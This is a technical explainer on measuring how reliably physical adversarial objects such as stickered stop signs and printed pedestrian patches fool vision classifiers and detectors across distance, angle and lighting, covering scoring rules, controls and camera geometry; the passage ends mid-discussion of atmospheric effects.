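# Testing physical adversarial objects across viewpoint, distance and lighting

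## What is a stationary sweep test?

A stationary sweep test measures how reliably a physical adversarial object makes a computer-vision model err. The tester leaves the object in place, photographs it from a planned set of fixed camera positions, sometimes under several lights, runs the model on each photograph and counts how often the attack achieves its aim. The object is a real item, such as a printed sign or a patch worn on the chest, whose appearance is designed to cause the error. The usual example is a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern meant to resemble graffiti, and a model trained on American road signs labelled it "Speed Limit 45".

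That aim depends partly on the kind of model. An image classifier gives a whole picture one label, usually with a confidence score. An object detector returns a list of boxes for the things it finds in a scene, each with its own label and score, and discards any box that scores below a cut-off. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, put the usual cut-off at about 0.5. To fool a classifier, a pattern has to change the label. A pattern can fool a detector in the same way, or it can lower the correct box's score below the cut-off, which removes the stop sign or pedestrian from the output.

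The reported success rate can also depend heavily on whether an attack is targeted, meaning it must produce one chosen wrong answer, or untargeted, meaning any wrong answer counts. Eykholt and colleagues put a sticker on a coffee mug and photographed it from 14 positions. The classifier gave the target answer, "cash machine", for 10 of the photographs (71.4%) and a wrong answer for all 14.

A single photograph that fools a model proves little about how an adversarial object will perform in other conditions. The printed pattern stays fixed, but the distance, viewpoint and lighting can all change. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of patches in digital reconstructions of real scenes, starts from the observation that a deployed patch's success depends on the camera's path, its distance and the patch's size in the image. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) altered a picture of a cat so that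 a standard classifier labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the altered picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". By comparison, a sign's image grows about eightfold as a car approaches from 40 feet to 5 feet. Because conditions vary this much, one photograph that the model labels correctly does not show that the object is harmless either.

### Conditions, grids and controls

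Suppose a tester wants to try a stickered stop sign at three distances (10, 20 and 40 feet) and three viewing angles (0, 30 and 60 degrees), all in the same indoor light. The viewing angle is the horizontal angle between the line of sight and the perpendicular to the sign's face, so 0 degrees is head-on and 90 degrees is edge-on. Each combination of values, such as 10 feet, 30 degrees and indoor light, is one condition. The conditions the tester photographs make up the grid. A full grid contains every combination of the chosen values, so here it has nine conditions.

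A test can also vary the elevation angle, the angle at which the camera looks up or down at the object. The invented test holds it constant, and Eykholt and colleagues advise testers to do roughly the same. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) varied it by 20 degrees in each direction, along with 45 degrees to either side and distances from 2 to 9 metres. Each added factor multiplies the number of conditions. The invented grid would have 18 conditions with a second light, and 54 with three elevation angles as well.

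Here is what the model might return for the stickered sign, if the attacker wants "Speed Limit 45":

| Distance | 0 degrees | 30 degrees | 60 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | Speed Limit 45 | Speed Limit 45 | Stop |
| 20 feet | Speed Limit 45 | Speed Limit 45 | Yield |
| 40 feet | Speed Limit 45 | Stop | Speed Limit 45 (model also errs on the unaltered sign) |

For each condition, the tester also photographs the unaltered sign from the same position in the same light. This clean control helps show whether the pattern caused an error. At 40 feet and 60 degrees, the model misclassifies the unaltered sign too, so the tester can't attribute the error to the stickers and excludes that condition, leaving eight eligible photographs. The attack success rate is the share of eligible photographs in which the attack achieves its stated aim. Here it is 5 of 8 (62.5%) for the targeted attack, and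 6 of 8 (75%) if any wrong answer counts. Without the controls, the results would have been 6 of 9 and 7 of 9.

Eykholt and colleagues give this rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_{d,g} \mathbb{1}\{f(A_{d,g}) = y^* \text{ and } f(C_{d,g}) = y\}}{\sum_{d,g} \mathbb{1}\{f(C_{d,g}) = y\}}$$

where *d* is the distance, *g* the viewing angle, *C* the clean control, *A* the photograph of the altered object, *f* the model's answer, *y* the true label and *y\** the wrong label that the attacker wants. The symbol 𝟙 counts 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. For an untargeted attack the first requirement becomes any answer other than *y*.

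Published grids can be as small as the invented one. Yan and colleagues had people wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at −30, 0 and +30 degrees. They ran 20 trials per condition, or 180 trials across only nine conditions. The repeats reduce the effect of the detector's random errors on the estimate at each position, but they don't show how well the patch works when the camera is 5 metres away.

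### Can an adversarial object survive a change of view?

Stationary sweeps grew out of a short dispute over whether physical adversarial objects were a real problem. Until 2016, researchers had mostly fed altered image files straight into a model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed pairs of clean and altered images on office paper, photographed the sheets with a phone, and used QR codes in the corners to straighten and crop the photos automatically. They then ran a standard classifier, Inception v3, on the cropped photos. Under the strongest setting of the simplest method they tried, which could shift each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, the classifier labelled 36.4% of the altered images correctly, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones. The alterations therefore often still worked after the images were printed and photographed.

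Subtler patterns survived printing and photographing much less often. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure this. It is the share of altered images that the model classifies correctly after printing and photographing, counting only images that it first got right when clean and wrong when altered. The rate was 12.5% for the simple method and 72.2% for a finer method that aimed at the label the model considered least likely, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

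They deliberately controlled distance, angle and lighting only loosely, to allow some natural variation. But they took every photograph in normal indoor light with the camera pointing roughly straight at the page, and the straightening step removed much of the remaining slant, so the experiment came close to testing a single condition. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) later remarked that the prints seemed to work only in limited settings, with small changes of view and light.

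In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing patterns would fail at most of the distances and angles from which a car's camera views a sign. They printed clean and altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them at 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a widely used object detector, on the photographs. Because the sheets were much smaller than a road sign, these distances stood in for a few metres on the road. With one of the patterns they had computed against YOLO itself, the detector found 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones. The pattern had almost no effect at the longer distance, and the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

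The numbers at 1.5 metres need some care because YOLO missed most of the clean signs as well, which left the attack few detections to suppress. A coarser pattern, computed against a classifier, was an exception and worked better from further away. YOLO found 47% of the signs with this pattern against 67% of clean ones at half a metre, and 7% against 30% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded, more cautiously than their title suggests, that a pattern tends to work best at a particular distance and to weaken on either side of it.

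They also fastened printed signs to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector returned "sports ball" for two frames in one run, but otherwise its results for the altered prints were much like those for the clean ones. They acknowledged that they had little evidence on angle. It came from one poster viewed from about 20 centimetres, where a single camera angle consistently produced the label "toilet". None of their patterns was designed for changing views, so the experiments could not rule out that such a pattern would work. The paper left open whether anyone could construct an object that stays adversarial under many or most viewing conditions.

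An answer arrived within about a week. In the post with the cat picture, Athalye conceded that ordinary patterns are brittle and showed that patterns computed over many random changes of view are much less so. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, expectation over transformation. At each step the computer draws random transformations, such as enlargement, rotation, shift, darkening and noise, and applies them to the current pattern. It then works out the probability that the model assigns to the wanted label in each version, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average. Formally, the method looks for the altered image *x′* that solves

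$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where *x* is the original image, *T* the chosen distribution of transformations, *t* one transformation drawn from it, and *ε* the most that any pixel value may change.

In one comparison, they tried to make a single picture of a cat pass for an oil filter at every magnification from 1× to 5×. A pattern computed for one view worked only at 1×. A second pattern, computed for five magnifications (1×, 2×, 3×, 4× and 5×), worked at those five but failed in between. Only the pattern computed over the whole continuous range worked throughout. Testing the second pattern at only those five magnifications would have wrongly suggested that it worked across the whole range.

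Athalye and Sutskever photographed printouts of such images with a phone from several distances and angles and reported that the effect held, without giving a count. A later version of the paper added a 3D-printed turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The classifier returned the target label for 82% of 100 photographs of the turtle and 59% of 100 photographs of the baseball. These are high figures for objects that a camera could view from any side, and they show that a change of view is not a sufficient defence. But they do not come from a sweep, because the photographer walked around each object and moved the camera up and down, so the percentages are not tied to known distances and angles. The method also guarantees nothing outside the distribution of views that its user chooses, and here that distribution included any rotation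 but let the simulated camera distance vary by only a fifth.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) remained sceptical a little longer. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, they ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that the stop-sign team had published. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues objected that the original experiment had cropped and resized each sign before classification, so that near and far signs reached the classifier at the same size, which removed most of the effect of distance and slant. A detector works without this prior cropping, because it must locate the sign itself, and it rarely places the box exactly.

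The objection had some merit. When Eykholt and colleagues replaced their careful crops with looser, partly random ones, the targeted success rate of one set of stickers fell from 100% to an average of 70%. But the wider claim, that there was no evidence of a physical object able to fool a detector, was contradicted about two months later, in December, by three of the four researchers who had made it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, some of them on physical objects, although the alterations had to be large.

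That settled whether such objects can exist, but not the set of conditions under which a given object works, called its operational envelope. Researchers have been slower to measure these envelopes than to make the objects. In 2025, Bagley and colleagues still complained that real-world assessments of patches are usually limited and qualitative, and they blamed much of this on the labour of making and testing each patch in a repeatable way.

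### Fixed and moving cameras

With a fixed camera, a tester can change one factor and hold the rest constant. If the attack's success rate drops between 10 and 20 feet at the same angle and under the same lamp, distance is the likely cause. With a camera on a moving car, distance, angle, blur and background all change together, but in the order and at the speed of a real approach. Eykholt and colleagues therefore ran both kinds of test, first with still photographs and then with drive-by video. The sequence of frames matters because a vehicle's software may take a majority vote over several frames, or retain a sign it has already recognised, instead of acting on a single frame. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of commercial sign-recognition systems, found that existing attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of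 certain systems but far less often than expected overall. A likely reason was that commercial systems commonly retain recognised signs, which separate still photographs could not have revealed, however finely the test conditions were spaced.

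## How is a sweep carried out?

When Eykholt and colleagues made their stickered stop signs in 2017, there was no standard way to test such objects, so they proposed one. Later testers borrowed its camera positions or its scoring rule, and some have kept the rest of the scene much more constant.

### The original protocol

The tester first chooses the camera positions. Eykholt and colleagues varied distance and viewing angle, because these change fastest as a car approaches a sign, and used 15 combinations:

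| Distance | Viewing angles |
|---|---|
| 5 feet | 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees |
| 10 feet | 0, 15 and 30 degrees |
| 15 and 20 feet | 0 and 15 degrees |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet | 0 degrees |

A full grid of these seven distances and five angles would have 35 conditions. Here the steep angles appear only close to the sign, and every photograph from beyond 20 feet is head-on.

At each position, the tester photographs the clean sign and the altered sign, keeping the camera at about the same height. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the ambient light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor. If the stickers failed at one position and worked at the next, the light may have changed along with the distance or angle.

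The next step is to crop each photograph to the sign before the software resizes and labels it, because the models were classifiers designed for pictures that show little besides a sign. Eykholt and colleagues did this by hand so that the crops would match the clean pictures from which they had computed the stickers.

Finally, the tester calculates the attack success rate, counting only the positions at which the model classifies the clean sign correctly. If the model misclassified the clean sign at 13 of the 15 positions, the stickers could still have a 100% success rate based on the other two. The rate means little unless the tester also reports how many positions were counted.

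In the original sweep this problem did not arise, because the classifier trained on American signs read the clean sign correctly at every position. With one scored result per position, each position was worth 6.67 percentage points. These were the targeted results:

| Alteration | Classifier trained on | Chosen wrong label | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a whole stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) |
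| "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) |
| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | American signs | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | German signs, with American stop signs swapped in | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | American signs | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) |

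A score of 100% can include images that were only narrowly misclassified. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave the sign with abstract stickers a confidence of 0.37 for "Speed Limit 45" and 0.31 for "Stop". It might have classified a second photograph from the same spot as "Stop". In the moving-car tests, the abstract stickers succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames against the first classifier and 87.5% against the other.

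Careful cropping helped the attacker too. With the looser crops described earlier, which always kept most of the sign in the picture, average targeted success for the abstract stickers fell from 100% to 70% on the American classifier and from 80% to 60% on the German one. Untargeted success was still 90% on the American classifier and 100% on the German one. The German classifier's untargeted rate with careful crops had been 13 of 15 (87%), so looser cropping mostly changed which wrong class the model predicted. But the paper gives no matching rate for clean signs under random crops, so the crops alone may have caused some of those errors.

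### The same positions with a detector

A detector locates the sign in the photograph, so no one has to crop the image by hand. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) photographed printed stop signs indoors from the same 15 positions and ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the photographs. They had designed one sign to be detected as a person and another as a sports ball. The detector labeled the first sign a person in 13 of 15 photographs (87%) and the second a sports ball in 6 of 15 (40%). It labeled the second sign a cake in 8 of the other 9. If any wrong answer counts as a success, including no detection, each sign succeeded in 14 of 15 photographs (93%).

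These rates depend on two choices that a classifier test does not involve. The first is the confidence cut-off, below which detected boxes are ignored. Chen and colleagues used 30% instead of the software's default of 50%, and described this as a stricter requirement on the attacker. It is stricter for an attack meant to make the stop sign vanish, because weak stop-sign boxes now count against the attack. But it can make a targeted attack easier, because weak detections of the target class count as successes. Four of the 13 "person" detections had confidences between 41% and 49%, so the default cut-off would have reduced the targeted rate from 87% to 60%.

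The other choice is what to do when the detector returns several boxes for the same sign. Chen and colleagues looked only at the box with the highest confidence. In three photographs of the person sign, the detector also reported a stop sign with at least 30% confidence, and in two of those another box had higher confidence. For a car that brakes at any stop-sign box, the attack would have worked in 12 photographs instead of 14.

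Their indoor results also include no clean sign. The detector found nothing when it viewed the person sign head-on from 15 feet, but without a control it is unclear whether it would have found an ordinary stop sign there. Outdoors, they did include a control, placing a purchased stop sign beside the printed one and driving towards both. The detector found the real sign in every frame. Of the 405 frames, it labelled the altered sign "person" in 190 (47%), missed it in 214 and labelled it "stop sign" in one. The targeted rate was therefore much lower than in the stationary test, although the detector still misread or missed the altered sign in almost every frame.

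### Scoring signs before printing them

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, used a sweep to screen patterns before printing them. They wanted to fool the speed-limit reader in a production car without access to its software, and guessed that fewer than 5% of their patterns would carry over to it. Printing hundreds of full-size signs to find the few that worked would have been slow and expensive, so they showed the signs on a television first.

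The researchers placed the camera 7 to 15 metres from the screen and varied the horizontal angle by up to 45 degrees to either side, with up to 15 degrees on a second axis. At each position they photographed the clean and altered versions of a sign, then ran a different classifier on the photographs from the one used to compute the patterns. They scored each sign by its untargeted success rate, using Eykholt and colleagues' rule. One sign, photographed from 28 viewing angles, scored 0.96.

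Morgulis and colleagues scored about 1,500 signs in this way, kept the roughly 100 that scored above 0.9, and picked some of those by hand to print. On a test track, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The count includes signs that froze the car's sign reader for about a minute, but excludes signs that the car ignored, which the researchers regarded as a sensible response to an attack.

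The gap between a score above 0.9 and a success rate of 40% could have several causes, since the car had different software, was moving, and saw paper instead of a screen. The filter probably helped, given the low initial guess. But the researchers tested only high-scoring signs on the track, so they couldn't compare them with low-scoring ones to measure how much it helped.

### Keeping the scene still

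Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2019) argued in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* that small changes in a scene can greatly affect how well an attack works, so a tester should change only the factor under study. They criticised earlier work that compared angles, distances and days without controlling which other objects were in view or reporting how the model performed without an attack.

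Their own tabletop test used paper patches two inches square to try to stop the detector YOLOv2 from finding a green vase in front of a black board. They stuck each patch to a sheet of Plexiglas 5 inches from the camera and stood the vase 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 inches behind the sheet. They fixed the camera's white balance, exposure and focus by hand, gave each bulb 30 seconds to warm up, and left the patch untouched while they switched between a halogen bulb and an LED. The five distances, two bulbs and two sideways placements made 20 conditions, and they recorded 500 frames in each.

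Even in this still scene, detection was erratic with no patch present. Under the halogen bulb, the detector found the bare vase in all 500 frames at 10 inches, in 298 at 15 inches and in 499 at 20 inches. Under the LED at 1 inch, it never found the bare vase, but it found the vase in all 500 frames when a square of plain white paper was in front of the vase. Without the no-patch recordings, a tester would have attributed about 200 misses under the halogen bulb at 15 inches to the patch, although the detector makes them without it.

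To allow for this, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero scored each patch by how much it lowered the detection rate, averaged over all conditions:

$$S(P,E) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{f_{\varnothing,e} - f_{P,e}}{n}$$

Here *E* is the set of conditions, *n* is the number of frames in each, *f* with the subscript *P,e* is the number of frames in which the detector finds the vase with patch *P* in condition *e*, and *f* with the subscript *∅,e* is the number in which it finds the vase without a patch. A patch that always hides a vase the detector would otherwise find scores 1, and one that makes the vase easier to find scores below 0.

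This score includes conditions in which the detector performs poorly even without the patch. Eykholt and colleagues' rule would exclude them. The patch has little to suppress in those conditions, so including them lowers its score. In slides on the same work, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledged that at 15 inches they could not tell a working patch from a poorly performing model.

The three optimised patches scored 0.536, 0.424 and 0.135. The plain white square scored 0.241, higher than the weakest optimised patch, partly because the patch stayed on the Plexiglas while the vase moved back, so it hid more of the vase from the camera. At 20 inches, the detector missed the vase in over 97% of frames across all four patches combined. Distance and concealment therefore changed together, although the test was designed to separate such factors.

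The 500 frames per condition also add less evidence than 500 independent measurements would. In 53 of the 80 combinations of patch and condition, the detector found the vase either in every frame or in none. Repeated frames of a motionless scene differ mostly because of camera noise, so they don't measure how the result would change if someone remounted the patch a few millimetres to the left.

It is hard to change the viewing angle without changing anything else. *AngleRoCL*, a 2025 study of patches meant to work from many angles, ran its physical tests by fixing a patch on A4 paper in place and moving a camera around it at a constant distance, so the background changed with the angle. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) instead rotated the patch in an unchanging indoor scene, which kept the background the same but changed how the lamp's light struck the paper.

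### Separating the pattern from the patch

The white square points to a weakness in the clean control. Anything fixed to a target hides part of it, and a photograph of the bare target cannot show how much of the damage comes from this alone. Testers therefore add a second kind of control, a patch of the same size with no adversarial pattern, such as a plain grey one. Here are six invented photographs of a pedestrian under three treatments:

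| Position | No patch | Grey patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres, 0 degrees | found | found | missed |
| 2 metres, 45 degrees | found | missed | missed |
| 5 metres, 0 degrees | found | found | missed |
| 5 metres, 45 degrees | found | missed | missed |
| 9 metres, 0 degrees | found | found | found |
| 9 metres, 45 degrees | missed | missed | missed |

With only the clean control, five positions are eligible and the attack succeeds at four, or 80%. But the grey patch also hides the pedestrian at two of those five, or 40%. A tester could subtract one rate from the other, which leaves 40 percentage points for the pattern. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) points out that subtraction may underestimate the pattern's effect when the grey patch itself causes many failures. At 2 metres and 45 degrees, for instance,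 the grey patch alone hides the pedestrian, so a tester cannot tell whether the pattern would work there.

They prefer to count only the images in which the model still finds the target under the grey patch:

$$\text{conditional attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

*G* is the set of those images, and *f* is 1 if the adversarial patch makes the model fail on image *i* and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, *G* contains three images and the attack succeeds on two of them, which gives 67%. This follows the same logic as Eykholt and colleagues' rule but uses a stricter test for eligibility.

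Liang and colleagues applied the measure to eleven models. They added the patches digitally, so their rates do not come from a physical sweep, but their scoring raises a problem that testers of newer models will also face. Some of the eleven were vision-language models, which take a written request and return the position of a box with no confidence score. These models can fail by putting the box in the wrong place. Qwen3-VL-2B failed on 20.1% of the eligible images from the same sources as the training pictures but returned a box in every case, so a tester who counted only empty answers would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

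The plain-patch control can greatly change a result. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied decals on vehicle roofs viewed from almost directly above, mainly in simulation. They compared each decal with a control of the same size and concluded that most of the apparent success against detectors came from having an object on the roof. The pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points on any of four detectors. Subtracting the control's effect in this way may understate the pattern's effect, for the reason Liang and colleagues give.

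It is safer to test two kinds of control patch, because no filler is neutral everywhere. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden weaknesses in AI models, compares optimised patches with black patches, patches of uniform noise and pictures of an unrelated sign. In the background of a scene, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, but the unrelated sign had some effect. Among the smaller patches, noise and the unrelated sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, while black patches succeeded more often in some attacks.

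### Cardboard figures and a screen

Bagley and colleagues use two such controls in the most controlled protocol for wearable patches described here. A person wearing a patch adds a lot of variation, because nobody stands in exactly the same pose twice or pins a new print in exactly the same place. The protocol is meant to keep everything else that can affect the result the same while the tester compares patterns, including pose, clothing, scene, lighting and the patch's position, size and orientation.

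Six life-size cardboard cut-outs stand in for people in a laboratory with controlled lighting, and a flat screen replaces the printed patch. With the camera in position, the tester records video while the screen displays each pattern in turn, as well as a blank black image and a patch of random noise. The black image is a control for the effect of hiding part of the figure, and the noise is a control for the added effect of a busy but meaningless pattern.

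The tester then extracts frames from the video, runs the detector on them, and records the highest detection score in each frame. The tester averages these scores for each pattern, and a lower average means a stronger attack. The tester repeats this at distances from 2 to 9 metres and over the horizontal and vertical angles given earlier.

An average score shows small differences between patterns that would not appear in a count of successes, but it is easy to misread. If a patch lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.6, it has clearly affected the detector, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the detector may still find the person in most frames.

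Bagley and colleagues tested two of their own patches against a well-known one from 2019, using the detector YOLOv2, and theirs did better at most distances and angles. As the camera moved back, the detector's confidence in detecting the figures fell even with no patch or random noise on the screen, and the effect of the adversarial patterns tended to shrink. But there were several exceptions, with large spikes in the results. The researchers described performance as erratic and suggested that imaging losses and ambient light might be responsible. Changes of pose or badly placed prints cannot explain the spikes, because the figures were cardboard and the patches were on a screen.

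In other tests, results change more smoothly with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) includes 540 phone frames of a printed patch. The detector's average precision, a summary of how reliably it finds its targets, rose from 60% to 85% between 0 and 9 metres, so the patch weakened with distance. A single pooled curve can look smooth even when results for individual people vary erratically, which might explain some of the contrast. Yan and colleagues, who tested at much closer range, describe their patch as more effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, which they call moderate distances. Patches tend to weaken further away partly because a pattern loses fine detail as it shrinks in the image.

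The results were also irregular across angles. Bagley and colleagues expected each pattern to work best head-on and weaken steadily towards the sides. The patterns roughly did so, but not consistently, and some still had an effect at the most extreme angles.

The patches did worse on real people. Volunteers turned, moved sideways and stretched their limbs, and both the new patch and the 2019 one failed in most of these cases. A good result on cardboard figures is therefore weak evidence that a patch will work on someone who moves. The researchers warned against comparing the two patches frame by frame, because the volunteers could only approximately repeat their poses, a problem the cardboard figures had avoided.

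Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors other than the one they had used to compute the patches, but gave no figures, saying that the results "were not good enough to be reported". This omission is unfortunate because the figures would have shown how far the results depend on one detector, and the paper itself criticises others for presenting isolated successes.

### Screen or print?

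A screen makes comparisons between patterns much fairer because the tester can switch patterns without moving anything, so each appears in exactly the same place, at the same size and in the same light. It also makes testing cheap enough that Morgulis and colleagues could score 1,500 signs.

Testing on a screen has drawbacks because most physical adversarial objects are printed. A screen gives off its own light, while paper reflects the light in the room, so a screen is a poor substitute when the tester wants to vary the lighting. Many screens also shift in colour when filmed from the side, and a screen stays flat, unlike a patch on a T-shirt. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that printers and screens can both reproduce only part of the range of colours in a digital image. That part is different for each. Researchers often add a penalty for unprintable colours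 when they compute a pattern. Bagley and colleagues left it out because they were using a screen, so their patterns might lose some of their effect on paper.

How much difference printing makes is uncertain. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), patches added digitally reduced detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions reduced it only to 0.90. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but that figure counts a barely visible change of shade the same as a large one. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of printing from that of the camera, because only the printed patches were captured by a camera.

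In an older experiment for *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), researchers tried to separate the effects of printing from those of photographing. They printed photographs of people and other objects, dressed these "paper dolls" in printed patches and photographed them. The prints were faithful, yet the patches were much less effective than in digital simulation. The researchers concluded that the main losses came from the imaging process, including the camera's processing and compression. If they were right, a screen test already includes most of the loss, because the camera photographs the screen as well.

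Schack and colleagues rotated a printed patch around three axes and repeated the rotations digitally. Both versions kept working at rotations of up to about 40 degrees around two of the axes but stopped working beyond about 20 degrees around the third, though the digital patch had a stronger effect throughout. When the colour of the light changed, however, the digital and physical results differed substantially.

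Shrestha and colleagues, who studied roof decals, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could produce, then restricted a decal pattern to those colours. In simulation, this made the pattern more effective against three of six models that label every pixel of an image, and less effective against two of four detectors. A tester therefore cannot correct for printing by subtracting a fixed amount from a digital result, because the correction may have the opposite sign for another model. When they tested real printed decals, they detected no effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted in simulation, since it only put the rate below 13.3%.

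A screen is therefore good for ranking patterns and finding the positions where they fail, but it is much less reliable for estimating the success rates of printed objects. A tester who needs those rates can use the screen to pick the most promising patterns, then print them and repeat the sweep with the same positions and controls.

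## Why do distance and angle change the result?

When the camera moves, the object covers more or fewer pixels and its outline changes shape. Working out this simple geometry before reading a sweep is useful because some results that seem to be properties of the attack are largely due to the camera positions.

### How many pixels does the object cover?

Suppose a flat sign of width *W* faces a camera at distance *d*. Lines drawn from the sign's two edges through the lens form a triangle in front of the camera and a smaller triangle of the same shape behind the lens. The width of the sign's image, *w*, is therefore in the same ratio to the focal length, *f*, as *W* is to *d*. If *f* is in pixels, *w* is too. When the camera moves round to a viewing angle *θ*, only *W* cos *θ* of the sign's width lies across the line of sight, so

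$$w \approx \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{d}$$

A focal length of 1,000 pixels means that an object as wide as its distance from the camera would span 1,000 pixels. Seen head-on by such a camera, a sign 0.76 metres wide has these widths:

| Distance | Width in the image | Change from the previous row | Width of sign covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 499 pixels | | 1.5 mm |
| 10 feet | 249 pixels | −249 | 3.0 mm |
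| 15 feet | 166 pixels | −83 | 4.6 mm |
| 20 feet | 125 pixels | −42 | 6.1 mm |
| 25 feet | 100 pixels | −25 | 7.6 mm |
| 30 feet | 83 pixels | −17 | 9.1 mm |
| 35 feet | 71 pixels | −12 | 10.7 mm |
| 40 feet | 62 pixels | −9 | 12.2 mm |

Moving the camera back by a given distance removes far more pixels when the camera is close to the object. More than half of the pixels lost between 5 and 40 feet are lost between 5 and 10 feet. At 40 feet, 62 pixels remain, and the camera would have to move back to 80 feet to halve that number.

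At 5 feet and 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5, so the sign is about 249 pixels wide, the same as at 10 feet head-on. Eykholt and colleagues' sweep included both positions. At 5 feet, though, the sign is still about 499 pixels high, so its image is tall and narrow and has roughly twice as many pixels as the 10-foot image. The near edge also looks 55% taller than the far one, because it is about 1.2 metres from the camera and the far edge is about 1.85 metres away.

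This difference in depth is why the formula is only an approximation. It treats every part of the sign as equally far away, which is reasonable when the object is small relative to its distance. For a camera pointed at the centre of the sign, the exact width is

$$w = \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\left(\dfrac{W\sin\theta}{2d}\right)^2}$$

At 5 feet and 60 degrees this gives 262 pixels, about 5% more than the approximation. At 40 feet and the same angle, the difference is less than 0.1%.

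### Why does fine detail disappear?

Each pixel records roughly the average colour of the area it covers. If the sign has black and white stripes 5 millimetres wide, each stripe spans about three pixels at 5 feet. At 40 feet, a single pixel covers more than two stripes and records something close to grey. Stripes 5 centimetres wide would still span about four pixels each at that distance, so a coarse pattern can remain visible at distances where a fine one blurs to grey.

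Bagley and colleagues point out that the same mixing happens in software, because programs resize images before a model processes them, which blends neighbouring colours. Enlarging a small crop gives a classifier the number of pixels it needs, but it can't restore the stripes. The far signs in Eykholt and colleagues' sweep therefore still had less detail than the near ones, even though cropping made them the same size.

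Bagley and colleagues responded by building patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which lose less detail when they shrink. But in digital tests, patches with fewer than about 1,000 such areas had little effect on the detector, and adding more beyond that number did not increase the effect.

The unaltered object loses detail too. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025), researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu found that distance, angle, height and light all affected a detector's confidence in ordinary pedestrians. A fixed camera had blind spots, areas of the scene where the detector gave people low confidence scores. A patch doesn't have to lower the score as much in these areas, because it is already near the cut-off. Greater distance can therefore reduce the attack success rate by erasing the patch's pattern, or increase it by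 making the target easier to hide.

### Why can one pattern work near and fail far?

In *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested pedestrians holding a printed sheet 72 by 50 centimetres at distances of up to 41 metres. With the same imaginary 1,000-pixel camera, the sheet's long side would shrink from about 206 pixels at 3.5 metres to 18 pixels at 41 metres. The pattern was 200 by 133 pixels, so at 41 metres each pixel of the photograph would average more than 120 pixels of the pattern.

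Cheng and colleagues argue that earlier patches failed at long range mainly because their designers simulated distance by simply shrinking the pattern. A real camera does more than that. Many cameras have a filter that slightly blurs the incoming light, because a sensor that samples fine stripes too coarsely can record false ones. Each element of the sensor then averages the light that falls on it, and the camera's software adjusts sharpness, contrast and colour. The air matters as well, because it scatters light and shifts distant colours towards the colour of the sky:

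$$I_d = I\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

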